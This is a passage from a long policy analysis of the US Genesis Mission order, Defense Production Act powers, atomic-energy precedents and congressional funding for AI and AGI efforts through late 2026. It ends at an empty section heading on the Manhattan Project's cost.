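A foundation model is a large model that researchers train on a wide range of data and then adapt to many tasks. A scientific one might learn from protein structures or materials measurements instead of mainly from text. An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal. In a search for a better battery material, for example, a foundation model could generate thousands of compounds, and an agent could simulate them on a supercomputer and send the best few to a robotic laboratory. The model would then use the results to generate the next batch.

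Federal data has already helped in this way. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its model for predicting protein shapes, on that collection. AlphaFold's makers won a Nobel Prize for it, but the model is nothing like AGI because it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter or planning a journey. A platform of such models could transform several sciences without reaching the goal that the Commission set in 2024.

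The platform's computers are less specialized than its models. Trump asked for machines that could support "large-scale model training", and a supercomputer that trains a chemistry model could also train a general one if it were large enough and had suitable chips. The order does not forbid training a general model, but it does not assign anyone to do it.

Wright had 90 days to list the computers available to the mission, including any that industry partners could offer, and 120 days to identify the first data and models. He had 240 days to review the robotic laboratories and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem. Trump left the scientific results to later annual reports.

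Those problems come from section 4, which gave Wright 60 days to list at least 20 "science and technology challenges of national importance" across six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. Kratsios was then to expand the list with suggestions from other agencies. It grew to 26 challenges, and Wright must review it every year. The Manhattan Project had a single product, so Groves could cut any work that did not lead to a bomb. Genesis spreads its effort over fusion reactors, medicines, computer chips and much else, and it could fail in one field and still succeed in others.

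#### Terms for companies

Section 5 covers cooperation with outside organizations that have advanced AI, data or computing. Wright may use cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory shares staff and equipment with a company but does not pay it. He may also let outsiders use facilities such as supercomputers. Trump told him to prepare standard agreements for sharing data and models, so that laboratories would not each have to negotiate from scratch.

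Wright also has to write policies on who owns inventions from the mission, who may license them, and how to protect trade secrets. Trump specifically included inventions from AI-directed experiments. Ownership of these could be hard to settle. If a company's model, trained partly on government data, proposes a new catalyst and a laboratory's robot makes it, the company, the laboratory and the scientists who produced the data might all want a share. Rules that favoured companies would make the mission more attractive to frontier labs, while rules that favoured the government would bring it closer to public ownership of the results.

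To use the platform, companies must follow strict rules on cybersecurity, classified information and exports, and Wright must set up procedures for vetting their staff. A frontier lab can choose not to use it, and the executive order doesn't require the lab to hand over a model, report a training run or fill a government order. Trump instructed the energy secretary, the science adviser and federal agencies, but no private companies.

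#### The limits on money

The order uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times. It limits the demonstration of the platform, the expanded list of challenges, the agencies' research on those challenges, the plan to bring in the agencies' data and equipment, the joint funding competitions, and the fellowships. Section 7 applies a similar limit to the whole order.

When Trump signed the order, Scientific American noted that it had no defined budget and came after large cuts to federal research grants. The White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments the following July, but the order provided none of that money.

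### The order and the 2024 recommendation

Trump did not cite the Commission in the order, and the two texts ask for different things.

| | 2024 recommendation | Genesis Mission order |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Acquire AGI, racing against a rival | Speed up scientific discovery with AI |
| Instrument | Advice that Congress could adopt or ignore | A presidential order to federal agencies |
| Lead body | None named, though the defense secretary would issue priority ratings | The Department of Energy, with general leadership from the science adviser |
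| Money | Multiyear contracts of no stated size | Whatever Congress makes available |
| Role of companies | Leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies would win contracts | Companies may join as research partners |
| Secrecy | Not mentioned | Security rules and vetting for users of the platform |

The Commission asked for more than Trump ordered. He set up a research programme that the leading AI companies could join, but he didn't give it priority over other buyers for supplies. But Wright and Kratsios could start work the next day, whereas the Commission's proposal needed Congress to act first.

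### A claim about scale, or preparation for something larger

The simplest explanation for the Manhattan Project comparison is that Trump and Wright wanted to convey size and importance. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that officials also likened Genesis to the Apollo programme. Apollo was a civilian project that the public watched on television, so anyone who uses both comparisons is probably not thinking of secrecy or military command. Hendrix noticed that Genesis resembled FASST, an AI-for-science initiative from the Biden years. The department had therefore wanted something similar before Trump returned, so Genesis looks more like an existing plan with a grander description than the start of a new relationship between the state and AI companies.

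The order could also prepare for a larger state role. It gives the government a list of its own computers and those that companies might lend, a secure place to train models, and standard contracts with the people who know how to build them. A president who later wanted a government AGI project would find all of this useful. Wright must report every year on any new "authorities" the mission needs, and could use the report to ask for powers over companies. In 1940 the atomic programme was itself so small that an observer could have taken it for minor research administration.

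The scale explanation fits the evidence better. Almost any large scientific programme needs security rules, contracts and an inventory of its computers, so these are weak evidence of later plans. Annual reports to the president commonly include requests for more authority. The atomic programme started small and led to a takeover of a whole field, but most small research programmes do not grow that way. The order contains neither power to requisition private computers nor money to train a general-purpose frontier model, and a request from Wright for either would be much stronger evidence of preparation.

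### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the White House changed its official name for AI. Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since the launch of the AI Action Plan in July 2025, when he called the technology "pure genius". On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would say "Super Intelligence" instead. A week later he signed an order telling the executive branch to use that term, or "SI", and to stop acknowledging the old one wherever the rule applied.

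According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the order defines SI as whatever US law already defined as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, which includes programs that recommend films. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Existing rules, contracts and grants kept their old wording, and some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

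The change makes official statements easy to misread. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". Under the order's definition, this means a race in AI, which officials had been describing for years, but an AI researcher would normally take it to mean a race for something more ambitious than AGI. Trump's remarks do not always distinguish the two meanings. He has said that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins" and that there will probably be no second place. On 4 December he added that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

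Genesis kept its purpose under the new name. In July 2026, before the change, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* described it as "a national effort to harness AI for science". The website now describes it as the "flagship SI-for-Science initiative". The mission had already grown from one department to more than 15 agencies by July, so the new name did not cause that expansion.

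The research is the same kind as before. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 projects that won awards in October. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a computer simulation of its experimental fusion machine. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA shapes fivefold, which could help researchers engineer hardier crops. A team led by Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, will design chips for space and other extreme conditions. Several project titles still contain "AI". In November Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, described his vision for it as an "Internet of Science" (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

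### Who pays, owns and commands

Congress pays for the federal share of Genesis through agency budgets, and private investors pay for Stargate and the data centres on federal land. The government owns that land and its laboratories' supercomputers. Frontier labs keep their own models, and ownership of joint inventions depends on the policies Wright adopts and the agreements partners sign.

Wright and Kratsios can instruct federal officials, but the order does not let them command frontier labs. Labs may compete with one another whether or not they join. Some Genesis work can be classified, but Trump also listed scientific publications among the results that Wright must report each year, which the Army would be unlikely to have counted as a success in 1943. Under Genesis, the government sponsors science and companies take part voluntarily.

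## What the law would let the government compel

In 2024 the Commission asked for a top priority rating for the supplies that AI needs and for multiyear contracts. Both legal tools already exist in some form. They let the government have its orders filled first and promise companies future business, but they don't let it take over or close a frontier lab.

### How a DX rating works

The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the Commerce Department rules that implement the Defense Production Act of 1950. A rated order is an ordinary purchase order with a priority code, a delivery date, a signature and a notice that the rules apply. *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules lists two priority levels, DX and DO. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year,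 nearly all of them DO.

Only the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary can approve a DX rating for a military programme. They reserve it for specific projects, such as the Trident submarine-launched missile. In 2007 Robert Gates, then defense secretary, gave it to a heavily armoured truck that troops in Iraq urgently needed for protection from roadside bombs. The code on an order also identifies the type of product, with A2 for missiles and A4 for tanks and other vehicles. In 2024 the Commerce Department changed the example in its rules from "DX-A4" to "DX-A2" because nobody was using DX-A4, according to the Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024).

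"Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" is a far broader category than missiles or trucks. It covers the inputs of a whole industry, many of which hospitals, phone makers and electricity companies also buy. The Commerce Department's system doesn't cover all of those inputs, because the energy secretary handles priorities for energy itself.

A supplier has little choice about a rated order. The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) says a company "shall accept every rated order received", whatever other orders it has. That duty remains in force, and wilful refusal is a crime. The company can't charge the government more than it would charge for a comparable unrated order. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can. It may normally refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or one from a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce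 Department can override both exceptions.

The supplier must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a DX order for servers leads to DX orders for processors, which lead to DX orders for memory. But American ratings do not bind factories abroad. The most advanced AI chips have mostly come from the chip maker TSMC's plants in Taiwan, where a DX order could not move the government ahead of other customers. A DX order would bind TSMC's newer plants in Arizona.

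Suppose an American chip plant can make 100,000 units in a quarter and has orders for 160,000, all due on the same day.

| Type of order | Units ordered | Units delivered | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| DO | 30,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Unrated | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

The unrated buyer gets a quarter of its order and has to wait for the rest. If the government then extended the DX rating to another 70,000 of those units because they were for AI, DX orders alone would total 120,000 units. The DO buyer, perhaps a radar manufacturer, would get nothing, and some DX buyers would not get their full orders. The plant fills orders of equal rank by delivery date, then by which arrived first.

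A customer that loses its place in the queue will probably get no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had contracted to buy steel cheaply before the government took the mill's whole output for the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. The Defense Production Act also protects a supplier from damages claims when it breaks a contract to obey a rated order.

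The secretary could already grant a DX rating to a Defense Department AI programme. The Commission proposed that Congress require him to do so. But a company can use a rating only for the quantities that its rated contracts require. A lab building AGI for the government could get priority on chips for that work, but not on chips for a commercial chatbot. The rating's value to a lab would therefore depend on how much work the government gave it.

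### Why companies want multiyear contracts

A one-year federal contract may include options for later years, but the government does not have to exercise them. A bank is unlikely to lend much against a contract that the government can let lapse each autumn.

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on a data centre and charges the government $1.5 billion a year to use it. A one-year contract guarantees a quarter of the cost, while under a five-year contract the company expects $7.5 billion. If Congress stopped funding the five-year contract after two years, the company would have received $3 billion. It could also claim a cancellation charge agreed in advance, perhaps enough to cover most of the remaining $3 billion it spent. The longer contract exposes the government to more risk but may lower the price, because the company can borrow more cheaply and buy parts in bulk.

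The Defense Department can already sign multiyear contracts, usually for up to five years, and needs specific approval from Congress for the largest. To sign one, it must expect savings, a steady need for the product, a stable design and acceptable technical risk. A submarine that the Navy has been building for a decade can meet these conditions, but an AGI system that nobody has built would almost certainly not have a stable design, and nobody could say in advance how large the technical risk was. The Commission asked for "broad" authority probably because Congress would have to relax these conditions.

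Even with broader authority, the government would need a new appropriation for each year of the contract unless Congress appropriated the full cost at the start. A dispute over an unrelated part of the budget can delay that money. A stopgap law that took effect in September 2026 kept most programmes at the previous year's funding levels until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). According to the text in the Congressional Record (2026), the Defense Department could not use the stopgap money to start projects that had no funding in 2026. It also could not begin multiyear purchases that pay early for parts in bulk, unless Congress later provided the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the law, *Division A*, describes this more broadly as a bar on entering multiyear contracts.

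Congress made exceptions, including up to $2.85 billion for national security systems. But a new AGI programme at the Defense Department would have needed its own exception or had to wait for a full-year budget. The companies in it would have faced the uncertainty that multiyear contracts are supposed to reduce.

### The rest of the Defense Production Act

The Act originally gave the president much stronger powers. The 1950 version had seven parts, called titles, and Title II let the government requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four titles expire in 1953. The government lost the power to requisition property under the Act, along with powers over wages, prices, labour disputes and consumer credit. Titles I, III and VII survived.

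Title I lets the president require companies to put certain orders first and direct where supplies go. Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that produce things the military needs. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that purchases and subsidies to fix one industrial shortage normally need an act of Congress once they pass $50 million. That amount would pay for a very small part of a frontier data centre.

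The government has used Title III money well outside the arms industry. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration spent $1 billion on coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline. One of these projects relied on a presidential finding that transformers and transmission lines are "essential to the national defense". Data centres need the same equipment, so a similar finding could support AI without naming it.

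Congress has also broadened the Act's definition of national defence and designated energy as a strategic and critical material, according to testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee (2025). Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, wrote that the Act "seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government". Few courts would be likely to stop a president from describing advanced AI as a matter of national defence. The harder legal question is what the president could then order companies to do.

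Title VII lets the government collect information from industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to order companies to report on their largest training runs and safety tests, but Trump later revoked the order. The same title lets competitors cooperate on defence needs under government-approved agreements, with some protection from antitrust law. Frontier labs could use such an agreement to pool their research, so American AI efforts might partly merge without compulsion.

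Most of these powers were close to expiring in early December 2026. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, and it lapsed in October and November 2025 before Congress revived it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a later extension to 30 September 2026, and the stopgap law extended it again to 11 December. The power to put defence orders first is among those that expire, while a few provisions, including the one on voluntary agreements, are permanent. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards a package combining government funding with the annual defence policy bill. The previous year's defence policy bill had included an extension of the Act.

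A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a longer renewal, to September 2031, on narrower terms. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the president use the priority power only in a national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies often, so this might not delay an AGI programme for long. The bill would also limit government control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days. That limit could matter more, because a project to build AGI could easily take longer. The Senate had no matching bill by August.

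### How far the power to give orders reaches

Legal writers agree more about the government's power to be served before other customers than about its other powers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) responded to the defense secretary's threat to use the Act against the company. Lawfare reported days later that the secretary had apparently dropped the threat. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, regards the government's priority over other customers as well established. Under that power, the Pentagon could use a lab's existing model before other customers did.

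Title I also allows the president to make a company accept a contract, and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary. During the Korean War the government used allocation to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. It has hardly used the power since, as James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge, has documented. Courts have therefore had few chances to define the power's limits.

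The strength of the government's legal case would depend on what it ordered. Whether it could demand a model without the lab's usual restrictions on use is disputed. Government lawyers could argue that the weights are the same, so this is the same product on different terms of sale. The company could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells nobody an unrestricted version. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein finds that the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government.

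An order to retrain a model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can require companies to supply goods that those companies do not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. The government could cite the Act's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology. But courts may apply the major questions doctrine, under which they doubt that Congress granted a vast power in vague words. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against Trump's emergency tariffs.

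He also compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests. The FBI was relying on a much weaker law, so the comparison gives the companies only limited support. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat training decisions as expression, a question they have not settled.

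Rozenshtein was writing about models that a lab already had, whereas an order to build AGI would be for a product that no company supplies or knows for certain how to make. On Baker's reading, the Act does not authorize such an order. Even on the government's reading, an order could put researchers to work but could not ensure that they succeeded. Groves relied on persuasion and a contract to get Du Pont's help with untried plants.

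#### Could allocation shut out rivals?

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a much more ambitious use of the Act. The president would first decide that a government AGI project was necessary for national defence, then make companies accept contracts to work on it and direct the country's supply of AI computing to it. Other labs could remain in business, but they would have too few chips for frontier training. This would effectively ban them from such training without a law against it or a change of ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but acknowledges that others dispute whether it would work without Congress or the courts.

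*Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), published in the Federal Register, sets out how the Commerce Department would allocate supplies. The department can order a company to reserve capacity for rated orders, to take or avoid a particular action, or to stay under a maximum quantity for a given use. For example, a cloud company might have to reserve half its AI chips for the government and limit the number it rents for commercial training.

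The law and the Commerce Department's rules limit the use of these orders to create a monopoly. Before controlling the general civilian distribution of a material, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Commerce Department's rules treat allocation as a last resort when priority orders are not enough. They also require the department to spread the burden fairly among suppliers, without making any company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. The department could change its rules, but a court would expect it to give reasons for the change.

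The history of the Act also weighs against the literal reading. Congress once gave the president an explicit power to requisition property and then let it expire. If "allocate facilities" let him take over the use of every large data centre for years, he would still have most of that power. This is not conclusive, because Congress may have wanted to end permanent takings but keep temporary control of facilities. Even so, the government would be asking judges to accept that a power it had barely used for seventy years allows it to create an industry-wide monopoly, and the major questions doctrine makes them less likely to agree.

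A president could still obtain much of what he or she wanted before a court ruled. Bullock expects a company to obey under protest, because refusal is a crime, and to ask at once for a temporary order blocking the demand. Judges can issue one within days, but they might hesitate while officials were warning of an urgent military threat. Baker points out that a power the government never uses can still give it enough leverage in negotiations. A lab that wants federal contracts and export licences has other reasons to compromise.

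### Seizure and the 1952 steel case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons and ordered Charles Sawyer, his commerce secretary, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on and ran the mills for the government. Little changed inside the mills, but the companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

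Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that Truman had no authority for the order. Two laws allowed seizures at the time, including the Defense Production Act, which still had its requisition title. The government admitted that it had not met their conditions, and described the Act's procedure as too slow for the crisis. The Court therefore decided that Truman couldn't seize the steel mills on his own authority, even in wartime, but it didn't rule out all government seizures of steel mills.

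Lawyers today rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had approved the action, weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes, and uncertain when Congress had been silent. The steel companies won partly because in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. A president who seized a frontier lab by executive order would probably be in the weakest position or the uncertain one. The president's lawyers could reply that letting a seizure power expire is different from forbidding seizures.

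The president still has a narrower power to seize plants. Under the 1948 draft law, he can place an order for articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses or fails to fill the order, he can take possession of its plant and run it. Another law allows something similar in war or when war is imminent. Congress wrote both laws with factories in mind, and a court would have to decide whether model weights are "articles" and whether a data centre full of chips is a "plant". Neither law would cover a lab that was already filling its orders, so the government could not use either to take over the whole industry.

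### Paying for what the state takes

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Owners usually receive the property's market value at the time of the taking, and they can sue for payment even if officials call the takeover temporary. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay a mine's owner for losses from a wartime seizure.

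Models and research methods can count as property too. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that the Constitution can protect trade secrets. If officials copied a lab's secret weights, the lab would keep its own copy but lose the exclusive control that made them valuable, so it would have a good argument for compensation. The amount would be hard to agree on because it would depend on what investors expected a future AGI to earn.

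A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion, more than half the Defense Department's yearly budget. The government can take a company's property if it has legal authority and pays for it, but at that price hiring a lab is much cheaper than taking it. Truman's managers needed to keep working steel mills running, whereas a government that bought a frontier lab could still lose the researchers who made it valuable, because taking a company's property does not oblige its staff to stay.

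### The Atomic Energy Act

After the Manhattan Project, Congress created a state monopoly on fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission the only lawful owner of this material and the owner of nearly all the plants that could make it. Private companies could still mine uranium ore and run government plants under contract, but they could not build plants of their own.

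Beyond its rules on ownership, the Act banned patents on making fissionable material and on atomic weapons, and promised compensation to people who lost existing patents. It also created a category of secret information called "restricted data", which covered the design of weapons and the production and use of fissionable material. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a scientist who had never worked for the government. Anyone who passed it on with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

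The federal monopoly on atomic energy is the closest American precedent for a single national project, but it was easier to create than an AI monopoly would be. The government had already paid for and owned the important plants, so it had few private owners to compensate. It could also define fissionable material by its physical properties, whereas Congress would have no equally stable way to define a frontier model. Biden's reporting rule used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training, which xAI's Grok 4 had passed by 2025. As training methods improve, a model below any fixed threshold can match an older one above it, so a definition based on calculations would need frequent revision.

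The monopoly also did not last as long as the secrecy. In 1954 Congress let private companies build and own nuclear reactors under licence because it wanted a civilian power industry. AI already has a large civilian industry, and many of its customers would lose a product they use every day if private frontier work stopped.

### What would need a new statute

Congress would have to pass a law for nearly every step that would make the effort a single national project rather than a large purchasing programme. For example, officials have no general power to classify what a private lab discovers with its own money, of the kind they had over atomic research after 1946. They can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, including a contractor's work for it, and can put secrecy orders on some patent applications.

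| Question | What existing law allows | What would need a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Agencies can pay labs with money Congress has appropriated | Long contracts for an unproven technology, and the money for a crash programme |
| Who owns? | The government can own what it buys or builds, and seize a plant in narrow cases | Taking over the labs or their models as a general policy, with compensation |
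| Who commands? | Officials can put defence orders first while the Defense Production Act is in force | A clear power to make labs build new systems |
| May rivals continue? | Priority orders can delay a rival's chips, and allocation might limit them further | A ban on private frontier training, or a lasting monopoly on computing |
| Who may know? | Officials can classify government work, including work by contractors | Secrecy for research that labs pay for themselves |

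## What Congress and the agencies funded and built

By early December 2026, two years after the Commission's recommendation, Congress had passed no law to establish or fund a programme to acquire AGI, and no member appears to have introduced a bill for one. Congress had told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI. The Genesis Mission did receive money, but apparently most of it came from budgets that agencies already had. The total is small compared with what the Manhattan Project spent, and even smaller compared with what AI companies now spend.

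### Congress and AGI

Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to use "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". The executive branch could design such contracts but still needed Congress to fund them.

The closest thing to a response began in July 2025, when Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced *S. 2604* (2025). The bill would have required the secretary of defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". A similar provision became section 1535 of the annual defence policy law for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. Congress gave the committee a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but kept AGI among its subjects.

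The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, whose members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the officials in charge of weapons buying, research, intelligence and budgets. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must meet at least every three months. It must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, write a policy for adopting systems more advanced than any that exist, work out how commanders could override such systems, and estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon would need.

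The committee must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. The Commission published no evidence on this in 2024, but Congress may now get some from the Pentagon. The deputy secretary must report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. Section 1535 does not define AGI, so the committee will have to decide what counts as AGI before it can say whether China is pursuing it.

Section 1535 gives the committee no money and no power to build or buy anything, and it expires at the end of 2027. The committee's estimates could support a later request for a large programme. But Congress asked mostly about "adoption", which suggests it expected the Pentagon to use advanced systems that companies had built.

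Other parts of the law also concern testing and use. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a team to set standards for the AI models the Pentagon develops or buys, and a task force to create isolated computer systems for experiments. AGORA lists another section that authorizes research institutes for AI in national security.

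In December 2025, Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah introduced a separate bill, the *GENESIS Act* (2025). Its one working clause would give Trump's Genesis executive order "the force and effect of law", so a later president could not revoke it alone. The bill provides no money. By early 2026 it had two co-sponsors, both Republicans, and had not advanced past introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025).

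### How much of the Genesis money is new

In July 2026, the White House announced a total of more than $5 billion in promises from more than 15 agencies. The total includes datasets and the use of research facilities as well as research awards and funding competitions. The Interior Department described its part in *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* as scientific information, resource assessments and technical capabilities. The National Science Foundation (NSF) offered more than $80 million for data infrastructure and up to $100 million for preparing datasets, and said its announcements built on earlier investments.

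The White House did not say how much of the $5 billion was new or over how many years agencies would spend it, so nobody outside the government can calculate exactly what share is new money. The available information on the Energy Department's part suggests that this share is small. The department's first $320 million, announced in December 2025, came from that year's tax law and other money that Congress had already appropriated, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). The Institute for Progress also found that most Genesis money came from the department's regular appropriations.

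For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers rejected the request, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices, which could include work already under way. The House version would raise the budget of the department's Office of Science by $125 million, to $8.525 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). Even if the whole increase went to Genesis, it would equal only 2.5% of the $5 billion.

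Neither bill had become law by late November. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, told Wilkinson, "We are limited by funding," but said he did not like complaining about it. He called Congress "an indispensable partner" and was on his way to lobby its members when the interview ended.

If Congress adds little money, the department can relabel AI work it was already funding or take money from other research. Griffin (2026) wrote in *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants* that the department was moving nearly 10% of the Office of Science budget, or roughly $800 million, to Genesis. The article appeared on the website of a company that sells help with grant applications. The only sum Griffin tied to the first round of grants was $293 million, about 3.5% of that budget. Gil disputed reports of diverted research funds when he spoke to Zhang in November.

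At a House hearing in December 2025, Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, welcomed Genesis but warned that cuts elsewhere in the science budget would harm it. According to AIP, she cited a proposed 7% cut to the Office of Science, billions of dollars in terminated grants and the firing of "world-class scientists". Her argument does not depend on whether anyone diverted money to Genesis, since a chemist who loses a grant cannot contribute data to an AI model for chemistry.

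### The projects and their funding cycles

In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for research on 21 of its challenges. It received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice as many as for any comparable call, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). On 22 July it announced 278 winners (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026).

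| Lead organization | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 60% |
| National laboratories | 87 | 31% |
| Companies | 19 | 7% |
| Nonprofit organizations | 4 | 1% |

Companies were much more often partners than leaders. The 342 participating institutions included 157 companies and 142 universities. Selection only opened negotiations, and the department could still withdraw an award.

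The awards to the 278 projects are too small to account for the $5 billion in pledges, although some reports linked the two because the White House announced the pledges on the same day. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026), for example, described the pledges as funding the projects. Tech Policy Press reported that first-phase awards would be worth between $500,000 and $750,000 each. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) that only one project had a second-phase award, worth $60 million over three years. The other 277 would therefore receive between $139 million and $208 million in total, bringing the sum for all 278 to at most $268 million, about a twentieth of the $5 billion.

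The large award went to Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory. Its 32 partners plan to use AI to design, license, build and run nuclear reactors at least twice as fast as now and at less than half the operating cost. Another project, led by Brookhaven, aims to simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid in a day. In October the department added 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. It also announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a graduate fellowship programme. That brought the total to 297 projects.

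First-phase teams have nine months to produce results and then compete for the larger awards. Huxiu reported that the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expected only about a tenth of them to succeed. The site compared this to venture capital, where investors expect most of the companies they back to fail. Some scientists thought nine months was too short for basic research and feared that teams would choose projects they could demonstrate quickly. For example, a group studying how reactor steel weakens over several years could train a model on old measurements in nine months but could not check its predictions against new ones.

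Gil's replies have emphasized the mission's size and length. He told Tech Policy Press that Genesis was about more than grants and would train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI. He described it to Wilkinson as "a decade-long endeavor". Second-phase awards give winners more time, such as three years for Prometheus. The mission's ten-year length is little help to the roughly nine in ten teams that don't expect to get such an award, because their money runs out after nine months.

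Tech Policy Press also quoted Eric Yu, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, who said his computer science department had limited its intake to three graduate researchers for lack of funds. The limit began in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his cuts can't have been the original cause.

### Did the department meet its deadlines?

Under Trump's order, Wright had to try to demonstrate a first working version of the science platform on at least one challenge by 21 August 2026. He also had to submit his first annual report by 24 November.

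The department had clearly built some of the equipment and software by the first date, 21 August. In July it promised the winning teams access to a platform with AI agents, models from industry partners and supercomputers at the national laboratories. It also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online in less than a year. But these announcements do not show that anyone had used the platform on one of the challenges by then, as Trump had asked. Gil said in November that preparing existing datasets for AI still required "a huge amount of effort", so at least one part of the platform was far from complete.

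On 24 November the department published a summary of the year. By then it had expanded its list from 26 challenges to 33 and counted 20 participating agencies. The summary was a publicity document, not the annual report, which goes to the president and need not be public, so Wright may have submitted that report on time without anyone outside the government knowing. The larger promise, to double the productivity of American science within a decade, is too broad to test after one year.

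### The Manhattan Project's cost as a yardstick

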